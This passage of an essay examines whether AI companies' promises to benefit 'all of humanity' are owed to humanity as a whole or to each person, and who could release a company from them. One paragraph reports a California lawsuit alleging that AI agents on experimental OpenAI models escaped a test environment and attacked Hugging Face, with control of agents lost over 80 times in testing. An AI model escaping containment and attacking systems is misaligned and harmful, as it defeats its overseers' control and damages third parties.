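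All the governments acting together would have a stronger case for releasing the promise, because governments do sometimes give up their citizens' claims. In the 1951 peace treaty with Japan, the Allied governments waived their nationals' claims arising from the war. The treaty was later an obstacle for American former prisoners who sued Japanese companies over forced labour. But many of the governments that would have to sign were never freely elected, and most have their own interests in AI, such as tax revenue and weapons. Some people are also citizens of no state. And if each government can speak only for its own people, the result would be nearly 200 separate releases, which would suit a promise owed to each nation better than one owed to humanity as a single body.

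A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who hear evidence and then decide. A global assembly of 1,000 members could resemble the world's population in age, income and religion, and its organisers could exclude anyone with shares in the company. The members would then be a representative sample, but nobody would have authorised them to act for humanity, as a client authorises a lawyer by hiring her. Jurors are also chosen by lottery, but they get their authority from the law that sets up juries. Assembly members go home after they vote, and nobody can remove them for deciding badly. The result would be even less trustworthy if the company paid for the assembly and wrote the question. List and Koenig-Archibugi give transnational deliberation a more modest and more convincing role, as an illustration of how a global demos might develop.

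OpenAI's nonprofit board has a better claim to act for humanity than one might expect. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement from the time of OpenAI's restructuring, its directors owe duties to the mission and to the nonprofit's public beneficiaries. The for-profit business also needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend the part of its charter that states the mission. The business can therefore look like the promisor, and the nonprofit like a guardian who could release it from the promise.

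But almost the same people sit on the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its business. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics that follows the restructuring, Zico Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also serve on the business's board in September 2026. The agreements required a second such director within a year of the restructuring. The two newest directors sit on both boards and run companies that are OpenAI customers. The nonprofit also holds a stake in the business worth close to $200 billion. The stake is meant to fund charity, but it gives the nonprofit a reason to want the business to grow.

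The nonprofit's safety committee has made at least some use of its powers. Kolter, its chair, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. But delaying a model holds the company to its mission, and the power to do that doesn't give a board the power to excuse the company. The open letter from Not For Private Gain (2025), which opposed the first restructuring plan, argued that even disinterested directors can't validly approve a transaction that clearly threatens a charity's purpose. If so, the board is in the same position as Ruth, who can't release herself from her promise to Tom.

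### The agreements of October 2025

Charities often exist for people who are too numerous or too hard to identify to go to court themselves, so American states let the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, protect the charity's purpose for them. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, and the attorneys general of both states investigated its plan to restructure.

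OpenAI had first proposed to take the nonprofit out of its supervisory role over the business. After pressure from both offices, it kept the nonprofit in control and turned the business into a public benefit corporation. California signed its agreement on 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced the next day that it would not object. The conditions that Delaware secured, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them, include these:

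- The nonprofit alone appoints the business's directors, and it can remove them.
- The business has the same mission as the nonprofit.
- On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, and not what shareholders stand to gain.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model.

According to the Delaware announcement, the attorney general also speaks for humanity, because Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

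This is an unobjectionable description of who may go to court in Delaware, but a weak claim to represent humanity more generally. Delaware has about a million people, or roughly one in 8,000 of the world's population, and only its voters can remove its attorney general. Its legislature can decide who has standing in its courts, but it can't authorise anyone to give up a claim that belongs to people in Peru.

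States also have interests of their own. The California Attorney General's agreement opens with several paragraphs about jobs, tax revenue and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy. OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to change the business's mission, and the same notice before moving either headquarters out of California. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta mentioned OpenAI's commitment to stay in California alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets. Delaware Senator Chris Coons went further in his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), describing the nonprofit as one focusing on "Americans' best interests". State officials are supposed to look after their states, so none of this is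 improper, but the same loyalty would be a conflict of interest in anyone who decided for humanity.

Neither attorney general released OpenAI from its mission. Bonta agreed that he "shall not object" to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI had left out no important facts and that nothing important changed. Under the same agreement he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none." Agreeing not to object to a plan does much less than releasing OpenAI from its mission would. If Ida's guardian doesn't object to the company's plans for a new pipe, the company still has to bring Ida her water. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the final plan as still contrary to the charitable mission, though much better than the first one. If that is right, the two offices may have failed to enforce the mission, but it remains in force.

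The promises OpenAI made in its agreement with California are clearly owed to California. OpenAI made them to Bonta, who entered into the agreement "on behalf of the People of the State of California", and the agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing. So California could release OpenAI from its commitment to publish an annual report on its progress, for instance, but that wouldn't change whatever OpenAI owes humanity under the mission.

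A better argument for the attorneys general is that courts can sometimes change a charity's purpose when it has become impossible or pointless to pursue, and the attorney general usually takes part. An attorney general might therefore help to end the nonprofit's legal duty, with a judge's approval. But a promise can outlast a legal duty. A man who goes bankrupt may no longer be legally required to repay the £500 he borrowed from a friend, but his friend hasn't released him from his promise to repay it.

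### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California Attorney General Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the plaintiff as "The People of the State of California". The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's business, and up to 100 others whom the state has yet to name.

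The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, that the attack was foreseeable, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, and that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. As of November, no court had ruled on the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state wants the court to make OpenAI change how it works, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

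Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breaking a promise to humanity, and he doesn't need to represent humanity to win. Other governments have also sued on behalf of their own people. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announces a suit over harms to Floridians, and Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mentions one by British Columbia over a school shooting. At least eight states already had cases against the company over its chatbot when California sued, the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

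All these governments can sue without getting in one another's way. If California wins an order for safer testing, the order will protect Californians and Australians equally, including in Australia, where OpenAI's models allegedly reached private data on government websites. The Australians won't lose any claims as a result. Enforcement can still hurt outsiders. For example, an order could slow research on a medicine that people in Kenya need, and Kenyans have no vote in California. But they too would keep whatever claims they have against the company.

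A release on behalf of humanity would leave nobody else with a claim. If California settles its case for a large payment, it gives up only its claims for Californians, and British Columbia can continue its own suit. If Bonta could release OpenAI from a promise to humanity, the same settlement would also end the company's obligation to humanity in Australia and Kenya, where nobody elected him or would get any of the money.

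## Which reading fits the AI companies' own texts

Nobody negotiated these promises with the companies, so the main evidence of what they promised is what they wrote, along with what they have done since. Lawyers interpreting a contract usually start with the ordinary meaning of its words, then look at its purpose, the rest of the document and how the parties later behaved. If a term still has two reasonable meanings, courts that follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts generally prefer the one that is worse for the drafter, who could have been clearer and shouldn't benefit from being vague.

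Similar methods suit promises outside the law. The eighteenth-century philosopher William Paley thought people should keep a promise in the sense they believed the other person understood when they made it. His example was a conqueror who promised a garrison to shed no blood if it surrendered, and then buried the soldiers alive. Likewise, a company can't escape a promise by appealing to a meaning it kept to itself.

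Later conduct is good evidence of what a promise means when both sides have accepted that conduct. Humanity hasn't accepted the companies' conduct, and a company shouldn't be able to narrow a promise by breaking it. The rule that unclear wording is read against its drafter also has limits, because it helps more with what a company promised than with whom it promised. A promise to each person separately is the hardest to escape, but doubt shouldn't always favour that reading, because such a promise isn't better for everybody. Someone who is ill and wants a company to hurry might prefer a promise that the company can be released from more easily.

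### OpenAI's Charter, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018 and still on its website in August 2026, says the company's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The words "all of" only moderately favour the distributive reading.

Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to use any influence it obtains over AGI's deployment to ensure that AGI is used "for the benefit of all". This is the most distributive phrase in the Charter. Because "all" isn't attached to a singular noun such as "humanity", it naturally means all people. The heading is weaker, since benefits can be broadly distributed without reaching everyone. The commitment also covers only the influence OpenAI obtains, so OpenAI would not break it if another company built AGI and OpenAI had no say in its deployment.

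In the same sentence OpenAI commits to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". Here "harm humanity" only makes sense if it means harm to humanity taken together, such as a pandemic. If it meant harming every person, OpenAI could enable uses that harmed everyone but one. Nor can it mean harming any person, because OpenAI would then have to withdraw ChatGPT the first time somebody used it to write a cruel letter. The words about power cover something that a total of benefits would miss. If OpenAI enabled one company to take charge of every government using AGI, it would break this commitment even if AGI also doubled everyone's income.

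OpenAI also writes that it will consider its mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". This makes the mission like a promise by Ruth to see that Tom gets to the airport, which she can keep by arranging for his sister to drive him, rather than a promise to drive him herself. The word "outcome" also suggests that fulfilling the mission depends on what AGI actually does for people, however good the odds looked beforehand.

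The Charter's most specific commitment is that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details in an agreement for each case. The rival could turn down the help, but it may not be able to release OpenAI from the promise to stop competing. OpenAI's stated worry is a race that leaves no time for adequate safety precautions, and such a race would endanger everyone. If OpenAI made this commitment to humanity, the two companies could not cancel it by agreeing to keep racing.

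### One client or eight billion

None of these phrases specifies whom the promise is owed to, though "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" comes closest. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, guardian or lawyer, must put another's interests ahead of her own in some matter.

*The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) compares the phrase with an American case about two business partners, Meinhard and Salmon. When their lease was ending, the landlord offered Salmon a more valuable one, and he took it without telling Meinhard. The court held that he should have told his partner, and Judge Benjamin Cardozo described the standard for fiduciaries as "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive". Latsonas finds it hard to see how a duty as broad as OpenAI's could bind anyone in that way.

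One difficulty is that "humanity" might be one client or eight billion. When a company's interests conflict with an employee's, the company's lawyer represents the company, not the employee. A trustee of a family's money usually acts for several people and must treat them impartially. Suppose a trust pays its income to a widow for life and leaves the capital to her children. If the trustee chooses investments that pay a high income but steadily lose value, he favours the widow at the children's expense. He must consider each person's interests, though he doesn't have to give everyone the same amount.

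If humanity is like the company, OpenAI could let Ida lose her field for the good of the whole, much as a lawyer can help a company dismiss someone. If humanity is like the family, Ida can insist that OpenAI consider her interests fairly, but not that she end up better off.

The comparison with the family seems to fit better. OpenAI put the sentence about its fiduciary duty under "Broadly distributed benefits", and in the next sentence it promises to minimise conflicts of interest that "could compromise broad benefit". Its concern there is how widely the benefits spread. Humanity also lacks the officers and rules that a company has. However, OpenAI writes elsewhere in the Charter of "the best interests of humanity", which sounds like a single client. Trustees of large pension funds already act for millions of people, some of whom are retired and want money now while others are young and can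 wait. Their example is a reply to the objection that nobody can be impartial between eight billion people who want incompatible things. A fiduciary for humanity would face a similar conflict between people who need a cure soon and people who will have to live with whatever a company builds in a hurry.

If OpenAI's fiduciary duty is to a class of people, OpenAI owes each of them impartial treatment. This would be true even if the benefit were collective, just as each member of a family can have a claim to fair treatment from a trustee who manages a single fund for all of them.

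Legally, though, hardly anyone except an attorney general could enforce such a duty. Latsonas notes that shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue directors who fail to consider its stated purpose. Under Delaware's statute on these corporations, a person's interest in the public benefit does not give directors a duty to that person.

The word "primary" is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI did later. Outside safety and security, the directors of its business now balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Microsoft holds roughly 27 per cent of the business, and employees and other investors hold another 47 per cent. If OpenAI's duty to humanity came first, one would expect it to come first when the company sets its prices too. OpenAI could answer that it never meant "fiduciary" in the legal sense. But Paley's test depends on how readers would understand the word, and most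 would take it to mean that OpenAI was putting them ahead of its investors.

### How "safely" came and went

The wording of OpenAI's official filings has changed more than that of its Charter. Under its 2015 certificate of incorporation, which Latsonas quotes, the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". This excludes some beneficiaries but leaves the rest largely unspecified. In its founding announcement, OpenAI said it aimed to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders". Two years later Sam Altman, its chief executive, told an interviewer, "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole." He referred first to people and then to humanity as a single whole. His remark is still one of the plainest statements anyone at OpenAI has made about whom the company answers to, though a company can be accountable to someone who has no power to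 release it from a promise.

The nonprofit also has to describe its mission in its yearly tax return. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected the wording from 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. He points out that the wording has legal weight, because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. The returns are also public, and The Fletcher School describes them as a way for nonprofits to signal their missions to the world.

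| Tax return | How OpenAI described the benefit | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2019 | To "humanity as a whole" | Collective |
| 2020 and 2021 | To "humanity" | Collective, less clearly |
| 2022 and 2023 | AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Collective, with a limit on risk |
| 2024 | AGI that "benefits all of humanity" | Distributive |

Gioino reported that every return before 2024 contained the word "safely", but the return for 2022 was the first to include it in the mission. Earlier returns mentioned safe AI technology separately.

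"Safely" limits how a company may produce a benefit. In the village where everyone gains 10 unless the dam bursts, suppose the dam has a one in a hundred chance of bursting. If it holds, the company has benefited the villagers, but not safely. Without the word "safely", a company that took a reckless gamble and won could say it had kept its promise.

OpenAI dropped "safely" from the one-sentence mission in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, but the change is less dramatic when we compare it with the Charter. The new wording is nearly word for word the Charter's mission, which never contained "safely". In the Charter, OpenAI also commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe, and it has not withdrawn that commitment.

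The 2024 return also lacks the words "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which Bizz Buzz quotes from the 2022 and 2023 returns. This may be the larger loss, because nothing in the Charter replaces them. OpenAI writes in the Charter that it expects to need "substantial resources", and it now has investors who expect a return.

### Musk's lawsuit

The largest court case about OpenAI's mission was decided on a time limit, so it did not settle what the mission requires. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and contributed $38 million, accused Altman, co-founder Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity". On 18 May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its advisory verdict, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury had deliberated for less than two hours.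 Mondaq's *When Timing Controls The Outcome* notes that the jury did not consider the merits.

The verdict therefore did not settle what "all of humanity" means. It also did not release OpenAI from its promise, since a promise can still be binding after the legal duty to keep it ends.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal International Business Times described as under way in July is in a different case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

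If the jury had reached the merits, it would have learned more about what OpenAI owed a donor than about what it owes humanity. According to Mondaq, OpenAI argued that Musk's money was a charitable donation and that he had known about the move towards profit without objecting. If he did know and didn't object, that might weaken his own complaint, but he couldn't have given up anyone else's claim.

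Latsonas reports that some former employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, also filed a brief in the dispute. They urged the court to take the limits of OpenAI's nonprofit form seriously. They have a better case than most people that the promise was made to them, because they presumably knew the mission when they took their jobs.

### What OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2026

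OpenAI's more recent texts contain both distributive and collective language. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that he wants a future "where everyone can have an excellent life". He wrote that AI can empower everyone to pursue their dreams, and that "society as a whole" will benefit from this. He also expects that "most people" could live more meaningful lives, and that AI will be hugely beneficial "on the whole".

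These phrases conflict less than they seem to. Altman's statements about everyone are mostly about what they *can* do or have, while his predictions tend to be about society or most people. One exception is his belief that people with easy access to AI will "massively improve quality-of-life for everyone". Overall, the text better supports a promise to give each person an opportunity than a promise that each person will end up better off.

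In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) were more definite about the opportunity in *Built for broad benefit*. They want to give "everyone on Earth" a personal AGI, and say everyone should have an opportunity for a meaningful share of the prosperity AI creates. They compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America, and admit that many of electricity's benefits "reached people unevenly". They end by describing a future in which OpenAI has achieved its mission and there is more economic opportunity "for the many". On a distributive reading, benefiting the many isn't enough. But nearly every American household eventually got electricity, and a mission without a date may allow for the same delay.

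The OpenAI Foundation uses similar language for its health programme, which it hopes will speed up research "so everyone can benefit" from better treatments.

As for who holds the promise, Altman wrote in April that democratic processes should settle key decisions about AI, and that AI labs shouldn't make them alone. But he also reserved the right to change OpenAI's operating principles, and promised to be transparent about when, how and why. OpenAI would then tell the public about a change without asking for its consent. He stated the mission separately, before the principles, so reserving the right to change the principles doesn't reserve a right to abandon the mission.

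OpenAI went further on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, which says we must preserve "individual agency" as well as "humanity's control over its own future". Agency belongs to each person, so it would be a failure if half the population lost it, even if the other half gained more. Control over humanity's future is collective, because no single person can have it without taking it from everyone else. Both are needed, since a majority in firm control of the future could still take away an individual's agency.

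The essay also contains something close to a promise not to act. The Free Press Journal (2026) reports that if superintelligence could only come at the price of human control, OpenAI would choose to go without it, and that it thinks all the leading labs should be ready to make the same commitment. This would be an indivisible performance, because OpenAI can't preserve humanity's control for Karl alone. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, despite a real competitive disadvantage, which is some evidence that it takes the commitment seriously.

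In a post accompanying the essay, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that society will soon "have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become. He treats this decision as belonging to someone other than OpenAI. But he doesn't explain how society would make it, and setting a limit on AI's intelligence is different from releasing a company from its mission.

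### The people who will lose

People who favour the collective reading argue that OpenAI must have meant that humanity as a whole would benefit, not every person, because sensible people don't promise what they know to be impossible. They say that every large technology leaves somebody worse off, and that OpenAI must have known from the start that many people could lose their jobs, since AGI is meant to outperform people at most paid work.

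The argument counts heavily against the most demanding distributive reading, on which AGI may never leave anyone worse off, even for a week. But it doesn't show that the promise is collective, because a company can promise something to each person without promising that much.

Suppose the company brings power looms to the village. Ninety villagers gain 10 each from cheaper cloth, and ten weavers lose 20 each because nobody buys what they make. The net gain is 900 − 200 = 700, an average of 7 per person. On the collective reading, the company has already kept its promise. It might instead have made one of at least three weaker distributive promises.

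It might have promised access, meaning that every villager can use the looms. OpenAI's 2026 texts support this reading best, because a personal AGI for everyone on Earth is a promise of access. But access doesn't guarantee benefit, since a weaver who is free to use the loom that replaced her may still be 20 worse off. Some people, such as babies and those without electricity, can't make use of access. OpenAI's conduct also doesn't fit this reading perfectly, because the company has long kept ChatGPT out of mainland China.

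Or the company might have promised each villager a fair expected gain. Suppose the village has ten crafts with ten people in each, and nobody knows which one the new machines will replace. Each villager then has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 20, so each expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. This is also the average gain, so if we imagine everyone as equally ignorant of their place in the village, the promise to each person is no different from a promise about the average. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend maximising average well-being. If we instead use what people really know, the weavers' prospects are bad from the start, because they know the looms are coming. Translators and illustrators are already in a similar position with AI.

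Finally, the company might have promised that nobody will be worse off once the winners have compensated the losers. The winners gain enough to do this, as they did when 99 villagers made up Ida's loss. To say that the looms *benefit* the weavers, the company must ensure that they get a little more than they lost. If each of the 90 winners gives up about 2.33, every weaver ends up 1 better off, and the company could then keep the distributive promise.

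The payments have to actually be made. Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't, an idea that goes back to Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks in 1939. That may be a useful way to judge a policy, but it doesn't help a weaver who loses out and is never paid.

OpenAI can't tax the people who gain most from AI, and Altman writes that governments may need to consider new economic models so that everyone can share in the value AI creates. This limit on its power needn't excuse the company. In the Charter, OpenAI counts its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others achieve the outcome. A government that compensates displaced workers could be one of those others, but if no government does so, the outcome hasn't been achieved.

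A promise to leave every person better off after compensation is still risky, because nobody can compensate the dead. OpenAI might fail to keep it through no fault of its own. Many promises carry this risk, which is a reason to word them carefully.

Which of the weaker readings fits best depends on how much weight we give OpenAI's later texts. Those from 2026 favour the access reading, but they come from the promisor alone, eight years after the Charter, and this reading is the most convenient one for a company that sells access. If we resolve doubt against the drafter, we should instead read the Charter's mission as a promise that each person will be at least slightly better off once any compensation is counted. Someone who regards "all of humanity" as a flourish will find this too generous to the listener and may reasonably prefer the collective reading.

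### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, chose words that lean much more clearly towards the collective. According to Willison (2026), the 2021 version of its certificate of incorporation committed it to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced this with "the long term benefit of humanity".

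Anthropic's earlier wording was collective, because a society can improve its culture or technology while some of its members gain nothing. The later wording seems collective too, since it lacks "all of" and refers to the long term, which many people alive now won't live to see. Both versions also describe an activity and its aim, so Anthropic could develop AI responsibly for humanity's benefit without producing any benefit and still have done what it said. OpenAI, by contrast, wants to "ensure" that AGI benefits all of humanity.

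Anthropic confirmed the later wording when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by its conduct, and its public benefit purpose, which is the long-term benefit of humanity. Because humanity's benefit is listed separately from the interests of the people Anthropic affects, it is probably something more than the sum of those interests. And since Anthropic must weigh that benefit against stockholders' interests, it hasn't promised that humanity will always come first.

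In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), which quotes this warning, counted 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in the document's 318 pages. Companies routinely warn investors in this way, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic has given up its aim. It does make it harder to argue, on an account like Scanlon's, that the company deliberately assured anyone of the result, but it is compatible with a promise to try.

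Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). This is a particular weakness of a collective promise without a stated measure, since the company could point to the total benefit, the average benefit or humanity's survival, whichever looked best. One of the experts, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

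Anthropic describes the job of its Long-Term Benefit Trust as helping to ensure that the company balances its goals responsibly. That doesn't include giving up a claim on anyone's behalf, though the trust might look like a representative of humanity because its trustees have no financial stake in the company and generally elect a majority of its directors. The founders will also hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

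In the short mission statement at the foot of Anthropic (2026), the announcement of the filing, Anthropic says it is dedicated to securing AI's benefits and mitigating its risks. It doesn't mention humanity or specify who gets the benefits.

Google DeepMind has described its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. This is close to Anthropic's purpose, and it is also an aim without the words "all of". Google's AI principles, revised in 2025, support the collective reading because they allow the company to deploy AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. A project can meet that standard even if it leaves some people worse off.

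Not every leading AI company has made benefiting humanity its mission. xAI says its mission is to understand the universe, which a company could do without benefiting anyone. xAI may have other duties, but its mission statement contains no promise that humanity could release it from.

In the table, "content" means what the company must bring about if we treat its words as a promise, and "holder" means whoever those words suggest could release the company from it.

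| Text | Content | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Distributive in a weak sense, probably a gain for each person after compensation. Collective on harm to humanity. | Humanity, more likely as a class of people with separate claims to impartial treatment than as one body |
| OpenAI's tax returns, 2016 to 2023 | Collective, with a limit on risk from 2022 | Not stated |
| OpenAI's tax return for 2024 | The same as the Charter's mission | Not stated |
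| OpenAI's principles and plan, April and June 2026 | Access for each person, and a benefit to society as a whole | Not stated, though the public should share in key decisions |
| OpenAI's essay on human control, November 2026 | Distributive on agency, collective on control of the future | Not stated, though Altman leaves one decision to "society" |
| Anthropic's certificate and prospectus | Collective, and only as an aim | Not stated |
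| Google DeepMind's mission | Collective, and only as an aim | Not stated |
| xAI's mission | No benefit to anyone | Nobody |

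## Whether a majority can give up what is owed to everyone

Altman expects society to decide how intelligent AI should become, and the usual way for a large number of people to decide something is to vote. Suppose a company that has promised to benefit all of humanity asks everyone to release it, and 70 per cent say yes. Many people would think this settles the matter, since much smaller majorities have changed governments and constitutions. Their reasoning might go like this:

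1. The company's promise concerns everyone.
2. A majority may settle what concerns everyone.
3. Whether to release the company is a question of that kind.
4. So a majority may release the company.

The argument works only if "concerns" has the same meaning throughout. If it means "affects", the first premise is true, but the second is false. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice greatly affects all five of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries.

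If "concerns" means "belongs to", whether the first premise is true depends on who the company made its promise to. If it made the promise only to 300 engineers, the other eight billion people have no claim to give up by voting.

The maxim that what touches all must be approved by all comes from Justinian's Code, where it required unanimity rather than the majority rule it seems to suggest. It applied to several guardians who shared the care of one ward and could end the arrangement only if every one of them agreed. Edward I of England quoted the maxim when he summoned the clergy to Parliament in 1295.

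### What has to come before a majority vote

Suppose, then, that everyone does hold the claim in some way. It still isn't obvious why a majority should have power over it.

John Locke, whom people often quote in favour of majority rule, made it depend on an earlier agreement. In *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he starts with free and equal people whom nobody may govern without their consent. If some of them agree to form a community, "the majority have a right to act and conclude the rest", where "conclude" means bind. People who don't join stay as free as they were before.

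Locke gives two reasons for letting the majority decide. A body has to move one way, so it must go where the greater force carries it. And if every decision needed everyone's consent, illness, business and disagreement would break up the community almost at once. In *John Locke's Argument for Majority Rule*, on his blog Supply Side Liberal, the economist Miles Kimball points out that this shows only that a community needs some binding rule. He thinks people fall back on simple majority when everyone in a group counts as equal. Locke himself allows a community to agree to require more than a simple majority.

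Jean-Jacques Rousseau asks in *That We Must Always Go Back to a First Convention*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), what right a hundred people who want a master have to vote on behalf of ten who don't. He answers that majority voting is itself a convention that everyone must have agreed to at least once. In a later chapter, *Voting*, he adds that the founding agreement is still valid if some people oppose it, but it doesn't include them. So if most of humanity agreed to form a body to deal with AI companies, its votes would not bind those who refused to join, and they would keep any claims they had.

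One objection is that hardly anyone has ever agreed to a social contract, and yet most of us think citizens should obey laws they voted against. Rousseau answers that once a state exists, living in it counts as consent. David Hume rejected this kind of argument because a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language isn't free to leave his country. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea. The argument is even weaker when applied to humanity as a whole, since nobody can emigrate from Earth.

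Jeremy Waldron offers a better answer that doesn't rely on consent. Drawing on Kant, he argues that people who can't avoid living side by side have a duty to support fair institutions for settling their disputes, whether or not they chose to join them. This explains rather well why a Norwegian who never agreed to Norway's taxes should pay them. But this duty applies only to institutions that exist and work reasonably fairly. No such institution has authority over everything people are owed worldwide, and a company can't create one by running an online poll. The second premise is therefore true only where an agreement or a fair institution has given the majority authority.

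### Sixty votes against forty debts

Suppose the village does have a council, and everyone accepts that its majority votes are binding. The company has promised £100 to each of the 40 households by the river to help them pay for flood doors, so it owes them £4,000 altogether. The 60 households on the hill would prefer a cricket pitch. The village votes 60 to 40 to cancel the debt, and the company offers to spend the money on the pitch.

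Everyone had one vote and nobody cheated, but the company still owes the river households £4,000, because the households on the hill voted to give up money that wasn't theirs.

If the company owed £100 to each of the 100 households and 60 voted to cancel the debts, the majority would also be creditors, but they could give up only their own claims.

The third premise is mistaken because deciding what a group will do is different from giving up another person's claim. The village can vote on the date of its festival, or on whether the council should sue a builder who owes it money. Ida may dislike the result, but she hasn't lost anything that only she could give up.

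Locke makes a similar distinction. A sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, but not to hand over a single penny, because the sergeant has his power in order to preserve the army, and the penny has nothing to do with that. Likewise, a village might have considerable authority over its members' common affairs but none over what the company owes Ida.

Locke then makes an exception for taxes. He says each person should pay his share only with "his own Consent, i.e. the Consent of the Majority". This is awkward because it counts someone who voted against the tax as having consented to it. But a fair tax differs from the vote about the flood doors, because everyone contributes to something that everyone uses. Suppose the village decides that every household must give £20 of its £100 to repair the only bridge. If the council may tax people at all, it can probably do this.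 The company still pays £10,000 in total, so the vote has redirected part of what it owes without releasing the company from any of the debt.

Elected governments sometimes interfere with people's claims more than this. In 1933, during the Depression, Minnesota gave farmers and homeowners extra time before lenders could take their property, and the US Supreme Court upheld the law the next year by five votes to four. The borrowers still owed the debt and had to pay something like rent in the meantime. When a government takes a field for a railway, it normally has to pay the owner. These cases are closer to overriding a claim than to releasing someone from it, because the lender or owner is still owed something.

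A majority can also sometimes stop a promise from being carried out without releasing the promisor from it. If the council controls building in the village, it can refuse permission for the dam. The company then doesn't wrong Ida by not building it, unless it lobbied for the refusal, but it may still owe her the nearest thing it can lawfully provide, such as flood doors. Similarly, governments could forbid an AI company to do something it had promised, but the company shouldn't describe that as humanity releasing it from the promise.

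### Why unanimity can be unfair too

The case for letting a majority decide is stronger when a promise can be kept only for everyone at once. If 99 villagers no longer want the dam they were promised and Ida still does, either she or they will be disappointed, and it seems odd to disappoint the 99.

Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that majority voting respects people who disagree in good faith, because it gives each person's opinion the most weight it can have if all opinions are to count equally. Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), argues that when people's interests conflict and everyone is biased towards their own, an equal say lets each person see that others treat her as an equal. On either view, Ida's veto seems to make her opinion count for more than 99 others.

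But refusing to give something up isn't always a way of outvoting people. Ida can refuse to lend the village her car without gaining an extra vote on transport policy. Christiano also denies that majorities may take away basic liberal rights, and he thinks an equal say is fair when people have roughly equal stakes. The stakes in the dam are far from equal if 99 people stand to lose a view of the river and Ida stands to lose her house in the next flood.

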